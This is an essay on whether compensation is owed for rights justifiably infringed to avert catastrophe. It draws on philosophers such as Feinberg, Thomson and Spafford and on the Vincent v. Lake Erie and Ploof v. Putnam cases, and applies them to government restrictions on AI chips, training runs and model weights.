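# Compensation for Rights Justifiably Infringed to Avert Catastrophe

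## What does it mean to infringe a right without violating it?

Moral philosophers and lawyers have long asked what a person owes after overriding someone else's right for a good reason. Usually, they consider cases where the only way to avert a disaster is to take or damage the property of someone who has done nothing to deserve the loss. The question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI) too, because a government might restrict what AI companies build or own to prevent a catastrophe, and it is unclear whether anyone would owe the companies compensation if the restriction were right.

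Much of the modern discussion starts from an example in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, by the American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1977). A backpacker in high mountain country is caught in an unexpected blizzard and will die without shelter. He finds an empty cabin, locked and boarded up for the winter, smashes a window, and stays inside for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the owner's furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought that the backpacker may clearly do all this. Yet almost everyone would also agree that he has to pay for the food, the window and the furniture afterwards, for the same reason that people have to repay a debt or return what they borrow.

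Russ Shafer-Landau's *Specifying Absolute Rights* sets out the conflict between these judgements as four claims that all seem true but contradict one another: (1) the owner has an exclusive right to use the cabin; (2) so everyone else has a duty not to use it without permission; (3) so it is impermissible for anyone else to use it without permission; (4) but it is permissible for the backpacker to do so.

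### Claim-rights, infringing and violating

The word "right" covers several things. Laura Valentini (2023), in *Rethinking moral claim rights*, reports a consensus that the core case is the claim-right, which someone holds against others who owe the holder a matching duty. Feinberg contrasted it with a mere liberty. A hiker who is at liberty to camp on an open ridge has no duty to stay off it, but nobody has a duty to leave the spot free for him, so he has no complaint if another party gets there first. The cabin owner has a claim-right, because other people owe her a duty to keep out of her cabin.

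To explain what happens to the duty in a blizzard, Feinberg borrowed a distinction from Judith Jarvis Thomson that most later writers use or argue with. In *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977), Thomson supposed that someone has a right that a certain thing not happen. To infringe the right is to bring that thing about, and to violate it is to act wrongly in bringing it about. Every violation is therefore an infringement, but an infringement with a good enough justification is not a violation. The backpacker infringes the owner's property rights without violating them.

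Thomson's example was a child who will die without a drug. The only available supply is in a locked box on your back porch, and you are out of town. She thought that strangers may break the box open and give the child the drug. She rejected the view that they do wrong but have an excuse. People are excused because of something like rage, ignorance or panic, whereas her rescuers can act calmly, for a child who is not theirs, after weighing everything that matters. It would also be false to tell them that they ought not to go ahead. On this view, a justified infringement is the right thing to do and does not need to be forgiven.

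Infringing a right can be permissible even when the owner refuses consent. Thomson considered a second version in which the rescuers reach you by telephone and you refuse. She held that they may go ahead anyway if the box and the drug matter little to you. In the opening chapter of *Compensatory Justice* (1991), edited by John Chapman, Loren Lomasky imagined a sign on the cabin door forbidding entry even in an avalanche or a nuclear holocaust, and thought the backpacker could ignore it. But Thomson would not let the rescuers kill you to save the child, and she would have them withdraw if the box and the drug were of immense value to you. Her explanation was that a right becomes more stringent, and so harder to override, the more its holder values what it protects.

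Lomasky worried that the distinction weakens rights too much. Some people who cross the street are jaywalking and some are not, so we can't tell whether a man did anything wrong just from the fact that he crossed. If infringing a right is like crossing the street, then rights seem to play no part in determining whether an act is wrong, and we have to establish that separately. Thomson's later book, *The Realm of Rights* (1990), gives a fairly good reply. It argues that a claim constrains people even when they may infringe it, because they have to seek the holder's release beforehand if they can, and if they cannot, they may have to compensate the holder for the loss afterwards.

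The second requirement is close to what philosophers now call the compensation thesis, the view that anyone who infringes a right, even permissibly, owes the holder compensation for the resulting loss. *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* argues against this thesis, and philosophers also dispute whether the backpacker's debt proves that the owner's right still held during the storm.

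### Compensation, apology and punishment

People who ask what the backpacker owes may have any of three things in mind, and they have different grounds.

Compensation is owed for the loss, even when no one is at fault, and it is not quite a purchase price. Lomasky considered and rejected the idea that the backpacker merely completes a sale to which the owner would have agreed by telephone. Even if I know for certain that you would take ten thousand dollars to let me paint a moustache on your picture of Immanuel Kant, I may not deposit the money in your account and start painting. Paying generously does not create permission. In another of Lomasky's variations, the backpacker could have used a commercial shelter next door but breaks into the cabin because it is cheaper, then pays the owner triple damages. He has still wronged her, even though she ends up better off.

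Compensation also doesn't have to cover the full loss. Thomson said that the rescuers in her example must at least offer you some of the cost of the box and the drug, though perhaps not all of it. The child's need is a burden for everyone to share, including you, so the rescuers may leave you with a share as large as their own. For this reason she preferred not to call the payment compensation.

A full apology admits fault, and the backpacker was not at fault. Feinberg expected him to express gratitude to the owner and regret for the damage, neither of which admits fault. The philosopher Philippa Foot distinguished regret from apology in a passage that Thomson quotes. If Foot misses an appointment because she stopped to help an accident victim, she says she is sorry, meaning that she regrets it, but she does not apologise or think she has to make restitution. Thomson found this cavalier about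 compensation, arguing that nobody may at will make others pay the full costs of her own altruism. Their views on guilt are more similar. Thomson thought that remorse over a broken promise is clearly appropriate only when the breach causes a loss and the person either was at fault for it, could have sought a release and did not try, or could compensate and does not.

Punishment requires wrongdoing, so a justified infringement does not warrant it. Thomson assumed everyone would agree that the rescuers deserve neither blame nor punishment. A violation, by contrast, is a wrong. In Chapman's summary of a chapter by Gerald Gaus, a wrong shows disrespect for a person, and transferring resources can compensate for the harm without righting the wrong.

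The distinction between infringing and violating a right matters when a government infringes the right. A state can compensate a company for a justified restriction without admitting wrongdoing, and declining to pay does not punish the company.

### A restriction that everyone grants is justified

A strict defender of property might still reject the first step and insist that nobody may override a right, whatever the stakes. Robert Nozick is the obvious candidate, but he did not commit to this view. His *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) treats rights as limits on action that good ends do not entitle people to cross, but in a footnote that Thomson quotes, he left open whether those limits hold when crossing them would avert "catastrophic moral horror", and said he hoped largely to avoid the question.

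The rest of this report assumes that the restriction on AI is justified. This is a demanding assumption, because the danger must be serious enough, the restriction must actually reduce it, and no acceptable milder measure can be sufficient. The backpacker with a commercial shelter next door fails the last test, even though the shelter charges about ten times the cost of the damage to the cabin. (Lomasky makes an exception only when the shelter demands most of his wealth and future earnings.) Many people doubt that any restriction on AI would pass all three tests. But a company under an unjustified restriction can simply complain that the government has violated its rights. It is harder to decide what to do about a company that has to concede that the government was right but still wants compensation.

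### What a government would be restricting

Three things matter most: training runs, AI chips and model weights.

An AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. The weights start out more or less random, and a training run is the computation that makes them useful. Computers work through an enormous amount of text, images or other data, repeatedly comparing the model's output with a target and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. A further run can start from finished weights and improve them. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.

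A government can restrict a training run without taking any of the company's property. It can forbid runs above a certain number of FLOP, require a licence, or order the company to stop halfway. A company that never starts loses only what it hoped to gain, but one that has to stop halfway may also lose much of the value of the electricity and computing time it has already used.

An AI chip is a processor that can carry out many of these operations at once. The largest runs use thousands of chips in data centres for weeks or months. Chips are the closest thing in the industry to the cabin's furniture, because they are physical, expensive and clearly owned by someone. A government can seize them, ban their sale or export, make owners register them, limit how many a company may link together, or require a device that reports their location or switches them off.

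Unlike furniture, model weights can be copied by anyone with access to the files, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. A government can order a company to withdraw the model from public use while keeping the files, to guard the files more closely, to give inspectors a copy, or to delete every copy. Deleting every copy destroys the property, much as burning furniture does. Disclosing the weights takes away only their secrecy, though that may have been a large part of their value.

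### Four facts that decide what the company can claim

The answers depend on whether the company had a right to begin with, who created the danger, who benefited from the restriction, and who acted. These factors are easy to overlook in the cabin case because they all favor compensation. The owner had a clear right and had nothing to do with the blizzard, while the backpacker broke the window and benefited from doing so. If one of these facts were different, it would be less certain that the backpacker owed the owner compensation.

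Feinberg thought that the owner might deserve sympathy or charity if the backpacker had infringed none of her rights, but that he could hardly owe her compensation. An AI company's title to its chips seems as good as the owner's title to her chairs. But its freedom to conduct an enormous training run may be only a liberty, which it has because no law yet forbids the run. In that case, a new prohibition would end the liberty without infringing any claim-right.

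The source of the danger matters at least as much. Feinberg took from Thomson the case of a murderous aggressor who drives a tank at you with an innocent child tied to the front. You have nowhere to hide, so you fire an antitank gun. You owe the aggressor nothing, but you have a strong obligation to make amends to the child's parents. Whether an AI company is more like the driver or the child depends on whether its own activity is the threat. The party that infringes the right may also have helped create the danger. One of Lomasky's backpackers is a thrill-seeker who sets out only when he hears that a storm is coming, and he has now broken into his forty-third cabin. Although he pays liberally every time, Lomasky holds that he violates the owner's rights. A government that spent years urging companies to build faster, then stopped them in an emergency, might be a little like him.

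Who benefits from an infringement can affect who should bear its cost. Thomson imagined a man who has to rush a sick child to hospital across a neighbour's land, ruining plants on which the neighbour's livelihood depends. He should normally bear the cost if the child is his own, but the neighbour may well have to contribute if the child is someone else's. Similar reasoning helps explain why a shipowner who saved his vessel at another man's dock had to pay for the damage to the dock. A restriction that prevents an AI catastrophe protects nearly everyone, including the company's owners, so there is more reason than in the cabin case to leave them with part of the loss.

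Finally, someone must have acted for a right to be infringed. Lomasky points out that if a meteor had flattened the cabin, the owner would have suffered a loss, but nobody would have owed her compensation. The same is presumably true of a company that abandons a training run because its own engineers become alarmed. If the government orders the halt, the company can seek compensation from it. But the government acts for millions of people, most of whom had no part in the decision, and it is not obvious that a rule for one freezing man also applies to them.

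## Does owing compensation show that the right still stood?

Almost everyone agrees that the backpacker may break into the cabin and that he has to pay for the damage. Feinberg and Thomson thought that the debt revealed something about the owner's right. Their argument goes like this:

1. The backpacker owes the owner compensation for the window, the food and the furniture.
2. People owe compensation only when they have infringed someone's right.
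3. So the backpacker infringed one of the owner's rights.
4. Nobody can infringe a right that does not exist at the time.
5. So the owner still had her right during the blizzard, even though it was permissible to break in.

Step 4 is hard to dispute, and steps 3 and 5 follow from the others, so a critic has to attack step 1 or step 2. Step 2 is easy to confuse with its converse, the compensation thesis. The compensation thesis is that anyone who infringes a right owes compensation for the loss, whereas step 2 is that a person owes compensation only if they have infringed a right. Someone could accept either and reject the other, and the argument relies on step 2, not on the compensation thesis.

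### Does the backpacker owe anything?

The philosopher Phillip Montague denied that a permissible act creates a debt, but he did not think such acts are morally trivial. In another of Thomson's examples, a bystander will die for lack of protein unless you take a steak from a stranger's freezer. According to Shafer-Landau, Montague held that the stranger has a prima facie right to the steak, meaning a right that holds unless something more important outweighs it. On this view, taking the steak overrides that right, so something still counts morally against the act even though it is permissible.

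A moral cost does not necessarily create a duty to compensate, though. In his chapter of Chapman's collection, Lomasky gives the example of an heir who would receive an estate if the dead person's creditors had no claim to it. The creditors' claims outweigh the heir's prima facie right, but they owe him nothing, not even gratitude. Lomasky thinks the cabin owner is in a different position, and he seems right.

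Nancy Davis defended the debt on grounds of fairness, arguing that right-holders should not have to bear losses that other people cause by infringing their rights. Montague replied to her and another critic, Peter Westen, in a single article. One of his points, which Jesse Spafford develops in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* (2025), is roughly that the person who infringes a right may gain nothing by it. In that case it seems fairer to ask for compensation from whoever did gain. In the porch example, that is the child whose life is saved, since the strangers who break open your box gain nothing.

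This is a good reason to doubt that the infringer must always be the one who pays, but it doesn't show that the owner should go unpaid. The backpacker broke the owner's window and survived because of it, so he owes her money whether the debt arises from the damage or the benefit. But if he owes it because he benefited, his debt is little evidence that he infringed a right.

### Could the debt have another source?

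Shafer-Landau accepts for the sake of argument that the backpacker owes compensation, but denies that only an infringement could explain why. He points out that a driver who fills up at a petrol station has to pay the owner, even though the driver has infringed none of the owner's rights. This example is weak because the driver owes a price he agreed to pay, whereas the backpacker agreed to nothing. Feinberg and Thomson could limit step 2 to debts that arise without an agreement.

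Shafer-Landau's more general point is harder to answer. If people could take other people's belongings without permission or payment, the consequences would be terrible, and that would be a good reason to make them pay whether or not they had infringed a right. He doesn't claim that this is the explanation, only that nobody has ruled it out. Davis's appeal to fairness is another possible explanation, and it might work just as well for losses caused without infringing a right. Step 2 requires every explanation of this kind to fail.

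He also argues that infringement cannot explain compensation by itself. Suppose I have to run across your lawn to save a child drowning in your neighbour's yard. On Thomson's view I infringe your right, but surely I owe you nothing. If only some infringements require compensation, something besides infringement must account for the difference, and Thomson's opponents can appeal to it too. But the compensation thesis applies only when there is a loss, and my running across the grass causes none. If I had trampled your prize roses, it would be much less obvious that I owed you nothing.

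Soriano, in *Resolving Conflicts of Rights*, defends Thomson by accusing Shafer-Landau of a logical mistake. She says that Thomson is committed only to the claim that anyone who infringes a right owes compensation. It doesn't follow that anyone who owes compensation has infringed a right, so the petrol station poses no problem for Thomson. Soriano is right about the logic, but Feinberg and Thomson inferred the owner's right from the backpacker's debt, which is the inference she calls a fallacy. Without it, they need another reason to believe that the right survived.

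### Perhaps the right never covered emergencies

Shafer-Landau holds specificationism, the view that rights have built-in exceptions and a justified act never infringes a right. The cabin owner has a right that other people stay out except in certain emergencies. The backpacker was in one of those emergencies, so he did not infringe her right. Christopher Wellman holds a slightly different version, on which the right itself exists only under certain conditions. On both versions, the owner had no claim against the backpacker while he was freezing.

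The best argument for specificationism comes from the meaning of "duty". Shafer-Landau gives up the first of the four conflicting claims about the cabin, the owner's exclusive right, because he thinks that a right entails a duty and that acting against a duty is never permissible. He complains that his opponents have never said which of these two premises they reject.

Most of them would probably reject the step from duty to impermissibility. As Spafford describes the usual view, the owner's claim is a pro tanto consideration, meaning that it counts against breaking in but can be outweighed. Shafer-Landau would say that a duty you may ignore is not a duty. The dispute seems to be partly about the word "duty". Soriano would instead give up the idea that the owner's right is exclusive, but she then concludes that during the storm the backpacker has no duty to the owner, which is nearly Shafer-Landau's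 view.

Feinberg objected that nobody has written out all the exceptions to even one right. If rights contain exceptions that no one can list, we seem not to know which rights we have. Shafer-Landau grants that a complete list may be impossible, since new situations keep turning up. But he sees no reason why a right can exist only if someone can know all its content, and we can know most of it. We can be confident that the owner's right does not require a man to freeze on her doorstep, even if we don't know how it applies to every other visitor.

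Thomson's more serious worry was that if we have to work out when killing is permissible before we can say what the right to life contains, the right cannot explain why any particular killing is wrong. Shafer-Landau replies that a right might have only a few exceptions, each covering a general kind of situation. We could then apply the right to new cases much as we apply any other rule. He adds that Thomson has the same problem, because she would have to weigh the same considerations to work out when it is permissible to infringe a right.

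This reply shows that the two theories have about equally serious problems, which is enough for Shafer-Landau's purposes. Soriano still wants to know where the exceptions come from. Her example of an exception is a government that needs somebody's land to widen a road. Most people would expect the government to pay for the land, but if the right to property did not apply wherever a road was needed, the landowner could not demand payment on the ground that the government had infringed it.

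Specificationists can answer this by building payment into the right. The landowner may have a right that the government not take her land without paying, but no right that it leave the land alone. Shafer-Landau considers a right of this kind in discussing the petrol station, whose owner has a right that nobody take his petrol without compensation. Such a right explains why people who take the property have to pay, and they infringe it only if they refuse. The cabin owner's right could have the same form. Her claim to payment would then be as strong as Thomson thinks it is, even though the backpacker infringed no right by going in.

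It may also seem strange that an owner who bought her cabin lawfully and has done nothing wrong can lose her right because a stranger is caught in a storm. Shafer-Landau answers that her right stays the same throughout, but bad luck has put her in a situation to which one of its exceptions applies. He says the same about the case of a runaway train that will kill five people unless the driver turns it towards one. All six have the same right to life, but its exceptions may apply to them differently because they are standing in different places.

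John Oberdiek also rejects the idea that a right can be permissibly infringed. In *Lost in Moral Space*, he tries to rebut Thomson's arguments for distinguishing infringements from violations. Andrew Botterell defended her in *A Defence of Infringement*, arguing that Oberdiek's criticisms fail and that the category of infringement is secure. Oberdiek explained in a rejoinder why he still disagreed. They disagree about whether there is anything between respecting a right and violating it. Soriano thinks there has to be, because the backpacker plainly interferes with the owner's property and plainly does not wrong her. For a specificationist, this interference is just a fact about what happened to a window. The backpacker's debt was supposed to settle the dispute in Thomson's favour, but it can't if a specificationist can explain the debt equally well.

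### Lomasky's moral balance

Lomasky agrees with Feinberg that the backpacker does no wrong, infringes the owner's rights and owes her compensation. But he begins by asking what rights are for, rather than inferring from the compensation owed that her right still stood.

He thinks of people as "project pursuers", who build their lives around ends that matter especially to them. I have no reason to care about your projects as much as my own, but each of us needs some room to act without interference. So I have a reason to leave you alone if you will leave me alone, and rights define that room. They can forbid an act even when it would produce more good overall. But they bind me only as long as respecting them leaves me able to live as a project pursuer, so they don't bind a man who must break a window or freeze to death.

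Lomasky explains ordinary debts of compensation with a doughnut shop. A vandal who smashes its windows upsets a moral balance between himself and the owner, and must pay her to restore it. A rival who ruins her by inventing a better doughnut may cost her even more money, but he owes her nothing because he has crossed no boundary. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman had argued that a social insurance fund could just as well compensate the victim of a wrongful loss. Lomasky disagrees because the owner has a complaint against the vandal, not the public.

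The backpacker is not a vandal, so it is harder to see how he upset the balance. Lomasky answers that an emergency suspends rights temporarily. Once the storm has passed, the backpacker and the owner each have reason to respect the other's property again. He can hardly expect her to respect his belongings if he ignores the damage he did to hers, so he has to compensate her. Lomasky thinks acting can be justified even when compensation is impossible. For example, he thinks a marksman should shoot through an innocent hostage to stop a terrorist from blowing up half a city, although nobody can compensate the hostage afterwards. But he expects a higher threshold for inflicting losses that no payment can make good.

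This is a plausible account of why the backpacker should pay. It is less successful at showing that the owner's right stood during the storm, because it is odd to say that someone infringed a right that was suspended at the time. The same reasoning would fit a right that lapsed for three days and then returned, if compensation was then owed. Lomasky also accepts that some inroads on people's property create no debt, and he understands minimum welfare entitlements this way. So even on his view, a government would have to show whether its own inroad created a debt.

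### How much depends on responsibility?

Suppose one of the chairs the backpacker burns has the owner's life savings sewn into the cushion, and the backpacker could not have known this. It seems harsh to make him repay the savings, but the owner could not have known that he was coming either.

Peter Vallentyne's *Responsibility and Compensation Rights* (2009) proposes a rule for such cases. Someone who is responsible for violating a right, for example because he does it knowingly, owes compensation for all the resulting harm. Someone who intrudes on a right without being responsible for a wrong owes compensation only for the harm he is responsible for causing, which excludes harm he could not reasonably have foreseen. A thief who burned the chair would have to repay the savings, while the backpacker would owe only for the chair.

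Vallentyne aims to motivate this rule rather than defend it fully. Its advantage is that justification affects how much is owed without eliminating the debt. The rule presupposes that the owner has a right to compensation, so it cannot settle whether Thomson or Shafer-Landau is correct. Vallentyne considers only owners who never pose any risk of harm to others, so the case of a company whose own activity is the danger would need a separate argument.

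### The trilemma

Spafford argues that we should reject the compensation thesis altogether. He begins with people who make reasonable mistakes. In one case, an unforeseeable glitch sends me an email from your account, asking me to do something and giving me your permission. I do it, and it costs you a lot. In another, your identical twin is a mass murderer on a killing spree. I have seen his face on the news, so when your car breaks down near my house and you come over to ask for help, I knock you out. Spafford thinks that these cases show a conflict between three claims:

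1. I have wronged you, because you never gave up your right.
2. Whoever infringes a right has to compensate the holder, and nobody else acquires that duty.
3. It would be unfair to make me bear the whole cost when I was blameless, and no acceptable theory of rights can be unfair in this way.

The first claim is hard to deny. You didn't consent or forfeit anything, since you didn't know what was happening. A specificationist could add an exception for misleading emails, but then my act would have been permissible, and Spafford thinks it was not.

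Renée Jorgensen would give up the third claim. She argues that somebody has to bear the cost, and that leaving it with you would be even more unfair than leaving it with me, because I at least made a choice. She adds that some people are more likely than others to suffer from mistakes of this kind, so if victims bore the costs, they would fall repeatedly on the same people. Spafford replies that the cost doesn't have to fall on only one of us. If neither of us is to blame, we could each bear half, which seems fairer than either alternative. He therefore rejects the second claim, the compensation thesis.

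If you and I split the loss, I still pay you half of it, and the compensation thesis as Spafford defines it requires only partial compensation. So the trilemma is a weak objection to a view like Thomson's, since she already thought that the rescuers might leave you with part of the cost. It is a stronger objection to the idea that only the infringer has to pay. These ideas are hard to tell apart when there are only two people. But if there were a thousand, Spafford would have them all share the loss, whereas under the compensation thesis I alone would have to pay.

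The trilemma is also less persuasive when the act was justified. The backpacker knows that the cabin belongs to someone else and what she will lose if he stays, and staying saves his life. Few people would find it unfair for him to pay for some furniture. According to Spafford, Thomson's later work already excuses blameless infringers from paying, though he objects that she gives no principled reason for the exception. Others may not share Spafford's sense of what is unfair. Heinzelmann, in *Compensation and moral luck*, argues that people can owe compensation for harms outside their control and that this is not troubling.

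### The argument from luck egalitarianism

Spafford's other argument starts from luck egalitarianism, a theory of distributive justice which holds that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others unless they have made a choice that justifies the difference. On this view, if a coyote bites you when you are a baby and leaves you in pain for life, others should share the burden, but if you are bitten while wrestling a coyote for fun, you should bear it yourself.

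Luck egalitarians disagree about which choices justify being worse off. On a common version of the theory, any choice you are responsible for does. Thaysen and Albertsen (2016), in *When bad things happen to good people*, object that this would deny compensation to people who make themselves worse off by preventing harm to others. Spafford adopts their idea that a choice counts against you if it creates a cost that somebody has to bear, but adds that you must also be to blame for the cost. Without this condition, if a coyote escaped from the zoo and bit you while you were jogging in a safe part of town, you would have to bear the cost alone.

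On Spafford's version of luck egalitarianism, blameless people never have to bear a special share of a cost. If a loss of *x* falls on one of *n* people who are otherwise equally well off, and nobody is to blame, each should end up bearing *x*/*n*. But on the compensation thesis, someone who blamelessly infringes a right has to bear a special share. So anyone who accepts the compensation thesis has to reject this version of luck egalitarianism.

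That will trouble only people already attracted to this version. Spafford accepts that libertarians might not mind, and that other versions support the compensation thesis by making people bear the costs of their own choices. His main reason for adding blame is the case of the jogger who gets bitten. But she has hurt only herself, and one can think that others should help her while also thinking that people who damage someone else's property should pay for it. Spafford calls a rule with this exception arbitrary. A defender of rights will say that the exception marks the difference between bad luck and crossing a boundary, which was Lomasky's point about the doughnut shop. The trilemma is the better of the two arguments because it requires only the premise that blameless people should not bear a whole loss alone.

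Spafford also argues that luck egalitarians don't need the compensation thesis. Suppose that we start out equal, and an act of mine raises my well-being by 10 units and lowers yours by 4. The net gain is 6, so equality requires that we each end up 3 units better off, and I must transfer 7 units to you. Spafford suggests that the compensation thesis might then require me to give you another 4, leaving you 7 units better off and me 1 unit worse off. That would be absurd, but a defender could reply that the thesis requires people to make good a loss, and the first transfer has already made good yours.

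If a right makes no difference to who pays, it is unclear what difference it does make. Spafford suggests that people who infringe rights by mistake should apologise. This works for the misleading email, but the backpacker did the right thing and has nothing to apologise for. If he also has no special duty to pay, very little is left of the right he supposedly infringed. John Gardner tied the debt to the right in another way. He thought that the reason behind a duty survives when someone fails to perform it. A passenger who forgets to pay her bus fare has the same reason to post a cheque as she had to pay on board, which is to help keep the buses running. Spafford replies that every other passenger has this reason too, so it doesn't explain why she is the one who must pay.

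### What a restricted owner could claim

Suppose a company has lawfully bought a warehouse full of AI chips, and a government justifiably orders it to destroy them. If Thomson is right that the company's property rights survive, and the compensation thesis is true, the government owes the company payment as a matter of right. The company would not have to show that it needs the money or that paying it would be good policy. The payment might still fall short of the full loss, because Thomson allows people to share the burden of meeting a need everyone shares.

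Vallentyne's rule would also give the company a right to payment, minus an amount for harm that the government could not have foreseen. That deduction might be small, since anyone who orders expensive chips destroyed knows roughly what they cost. But his rule applies to owners who pose no risk, and the company might pose one. Lomasky's account would support payment once the emergency was over and normal relations resumed. It is less clear what his account implies for a permanent ban, because there may be no "afterwards" in which to restore the balance.

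Montague and Spafford would deny that the infringement gives the company a special claim against the government, but they could still support payment on other grounds. If those who benefit from an infringement should bear its cost, as Montague's reply to Davis suggests, then taxpayers might owe the company something for their safety. Adina Preda has proposed that when someone infringes one claim as an unavoidable side effect of enforcing another, everyone who had a duty to secure the second claim should share the cost. Spafford would spread an undeserved loss over everyone, which would leave the company with a tiny share of it, but his calculation assumes that everyone starts out equally well off. Shareholders who were still richer than most taxpayers after the company lost its chips would have no egalitarian claim to a transfer.

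A specificationist could hold either that the company has a right to compensation or that it doesn't. If the company's right to its chips has an exception for catastrophes, the government infringes nothing by destroying them, and the case for payment has to rest on fairness or on the effects of leaving owners unpaid. If the exception applies only when the government pays, the company has a right to the money. Shafer-Landau is clear that specificationism describes the structure of rights and does not settle what exceptions they contain, so a government that accepted his view could still not know whether it had to pay.

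## Why did the shipowner have to pay in Vincent v. Lake Erie?

Before Feinberg invented the backpacker, a Minnesota court had faced a similar problem in a real case. On 27 November 1905 the steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm came in from the northeast. By the time the crew finished, at about ten that night, the wind was blowing at fifty miles an hour and getting stronger. They signalled for a tug to tow them out, but the storm was too severe for any to come. Hardly anything moved in the harbour until the morning of the 29th. So the crew kept the Reynolds tied up, and whenever a rope chafed or snapped they replaced it, sometimes with a thicker one. Meanwhile, the wind and waves kept lifting the ship and throwing it against the dock.

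The dock's owners sued the ship's owner, the Lake Erie Transportation Company, for $1,200. A jury gave them $500, and the Minnesota Supreme Court (1910) upheld the award on 14 January.

The court rejected the dock owners' claim that the crew had been negligent. One witness said the crew could have hauled the ship into a slip, and that at worst it would have run aground on soft mud. Writing for the majority in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, O'Brien (1910) replied that the witness had not been in Duluth that night, and that a crew in a storm need only be reasonably careful and doesn't have to try every experiment someone might suggest later. He thought keeping the ship at the dock was good seamanship.

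The company argued that it could not be liable if its crew had done everything right. O'Brien agreed in part. He wrote that the storm had suspended the ordinary rules of property, so the company did not have to pay for what the storm did by itself. It would have owed nothing if the Reynolds had become disabled while entering the harbour and the storm had thrown her against the dock, or if her ropes had parted without anyone's negligence and she had hit another boat. But the crew had deliberately held her against the dock to save her, so the company had to pay for the damage to the dock.

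O'Brien said that theologians hold that a starving man may, without moral guilt, take what he needs to survive, but the man would surely have to pay for it "when he became able to do so". And if the crew had tied up the ship with a valuable cable they found lying on the dock, nobody would deny that the company owed the cable's owner its value, however desperate the situation. The cable is the better comparison, because using up someone's cable seems little different from using up someone's dock. O'Brien added that the state also has to compensate people when public necessity requires it to take their property. However, courts have often excused officials who destroy property in an emergency.

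Judge Lewis dissented, and Judge Jaggard agreed with him. Lewis thought the damage was an unavoidable accident. On the majority's reasoning, he said, the company would have owed nothing if the first ropes had held, or if the crew had used the stronger ones from the start. Since the crew could not have known how bad the storm would be, he found it odd to make the company pay because they had to change the ropes.

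O'Brien did not quite say that the company would have escaped liability if the first ropes had held. A crew who decide to stay tied up have made a choice, even if they never touch a rope again. But if that choice is enough for liability, any ship that sits out a gale at its berth has to pay for damage to the dock. Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, sides with Lewis on this point. He imagines a guest who parks in the driveway of a friend's beach house, where a storm throws the car against the house. It seems wrong to make the guest pay merely because the house stopped the car from going into the sea. But the guest did not decide to use the house as a buffer, while the crew could see the ship damaging the dock and kept holding her there.

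Lewis's other objection is harder to answer. He said that people who build a dock in navigable water and contract with shipowners to use it take the risk that a storm will catch a ship there. The shipping company claimed that part of the cargo was for the dock's owners, and that it had put the ship where they told it to. If so, the company was a customer whose ship stayed too long, which is rather different from a stranger who breaks into a cabin. The majority did not say why the dock's owners should not bear a risk that came with their business.

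### The family on Lake Champlain

O'Brien relied partly on a Vermont case in which a boat owner sued a dock owner. In November 1904 a storm caught Sylvester Ploof, his wife and two of their children in a loaded sloop on Lake Champlain. Ploof tied up at a dock on Henry Putnam's island, but Putnam's caretaker untied the boat. The storm drove it ashore, destroying it and injuring the family.

Putnam argued that Ploof had no case even if all of this was true. Writing for the Vermont Supreme Court in *Ploof v. Putnam*, Munson (1908) rejected the argument. He cited old cases in which necessity excused what would otherwise have been a trespass. Travellers who find the road blocked may cross the land beside it, and a man running from an attacker may cross someone else's field. In another case, a farmer used a dog to chase stray sheep off his land, and the court did not hold him liable when the dog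 followed them into the next field before he could call it back. Munson thought that the doctrine applied with special force to saving human life. Putnam also complained that Ploof had not ruled out natural objects to which he could have moored just as safely, but Munson left that question to the trial.

*Cases in Context* (Vogel, 2001) reports that Putnam was a millionaire who rarely visited the island, while the Ploofs were a poor family of French-Canadian descent who lived on their boat and carried firewood for a living. The owners of the summer houses called them pirates and accused them of stealing. According to Vogel, the caretaker untied the boat because he knew who they were. Ploof won $650 at the trial in 1909.

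The decision gave Ploof a claim-right against Putnam, the dock's owner, and not just a liberty to use the dock. For as long as the storm lasted, Putnam had a duty to leave the boat where it was. If Ploof's position had been like that of Feinberg's hiker on the open ridge, Putnam could have untied the boat without owing him anything.

### An incomplete privilege

Lawyers call the rule in these cases private necessity, the legal privilege to use or damage someone else's property to save yourself or your own property from a greater harm. Someone who acts in self-defence usually has a complete privilege, so he owes his attacker nothing. In a 1926 article, the legal scholar Francis Bohlen described necessity as an incomplete privilege, meaning that the owner may not resist, but whoever uses the property has to pay for the damage.

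The American Law Institute adopted this rule in its Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law that does not itself bind courts. As Christie reports, section 197 lets people enter someone else's land to prevent serious harm to themselves, other people or property, but makes them pay for any harm they do there. Section 263, which covers movable things, applied in the first edition (1934) only to saving people from death or serious injury. The second edition (1965) extended it to saving property and allowed people to take things even when the owner objects. The second edition also makes rescuers pay for what they damage in saving a third person, a question the first had left open.

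The rule fits both cases, but neither court applied all of it. The Vermont court did not need to decide whether Ploof would have had to pay for damage to the dock. O'Brien said in passing that Ploof would have had to. Nobody in Duluth tried to cast the Reynolds off. The drafters of the second Restatement admitted that there was "scarcely any authority" for their rule about movable things.

Bohlen's phrase also doesn't explain why the user has to pay. The drafters justified the other half of the rule as a way to stop owners from using force against people in an emergency, but that reason would apply equally well if the user didn't have to pay. Scholars disagree about what does explain the duty to pay, and their debate filled a whole issue of Issues in Legal Scholarship, *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co. and the Doctrine of Necessity* (2005).

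### Paying for what you gain

One possible explanation is Thomson's view that the dock owners still had their right despite the storm. Another is unjust enrichment, the legal principle that people who gain unfairly at someone else's expense must give up the gain. On this account, the company had to pay because it saved its ship by letting it damage the dock.

But suppose the Reynolds had battered the dock all night, and then her last rope had snapped at dawn and she had sunk. The company would have gained nothing, so it would have had nothing to give up. Yet the damage to the dock would have been the same, and the crew would have caused it just as deliberately. It would be strange if the dock's owners lost their claim because the ship had sunk. O'Brien's opinion is ambiguous on this point. At one point he says the company is liable because the crew "preserved the ship at the expense of the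 dock". In his last paragraph he says the company used the dock "for the purpose of preserving" the ship, which would be true even if she had sunk.

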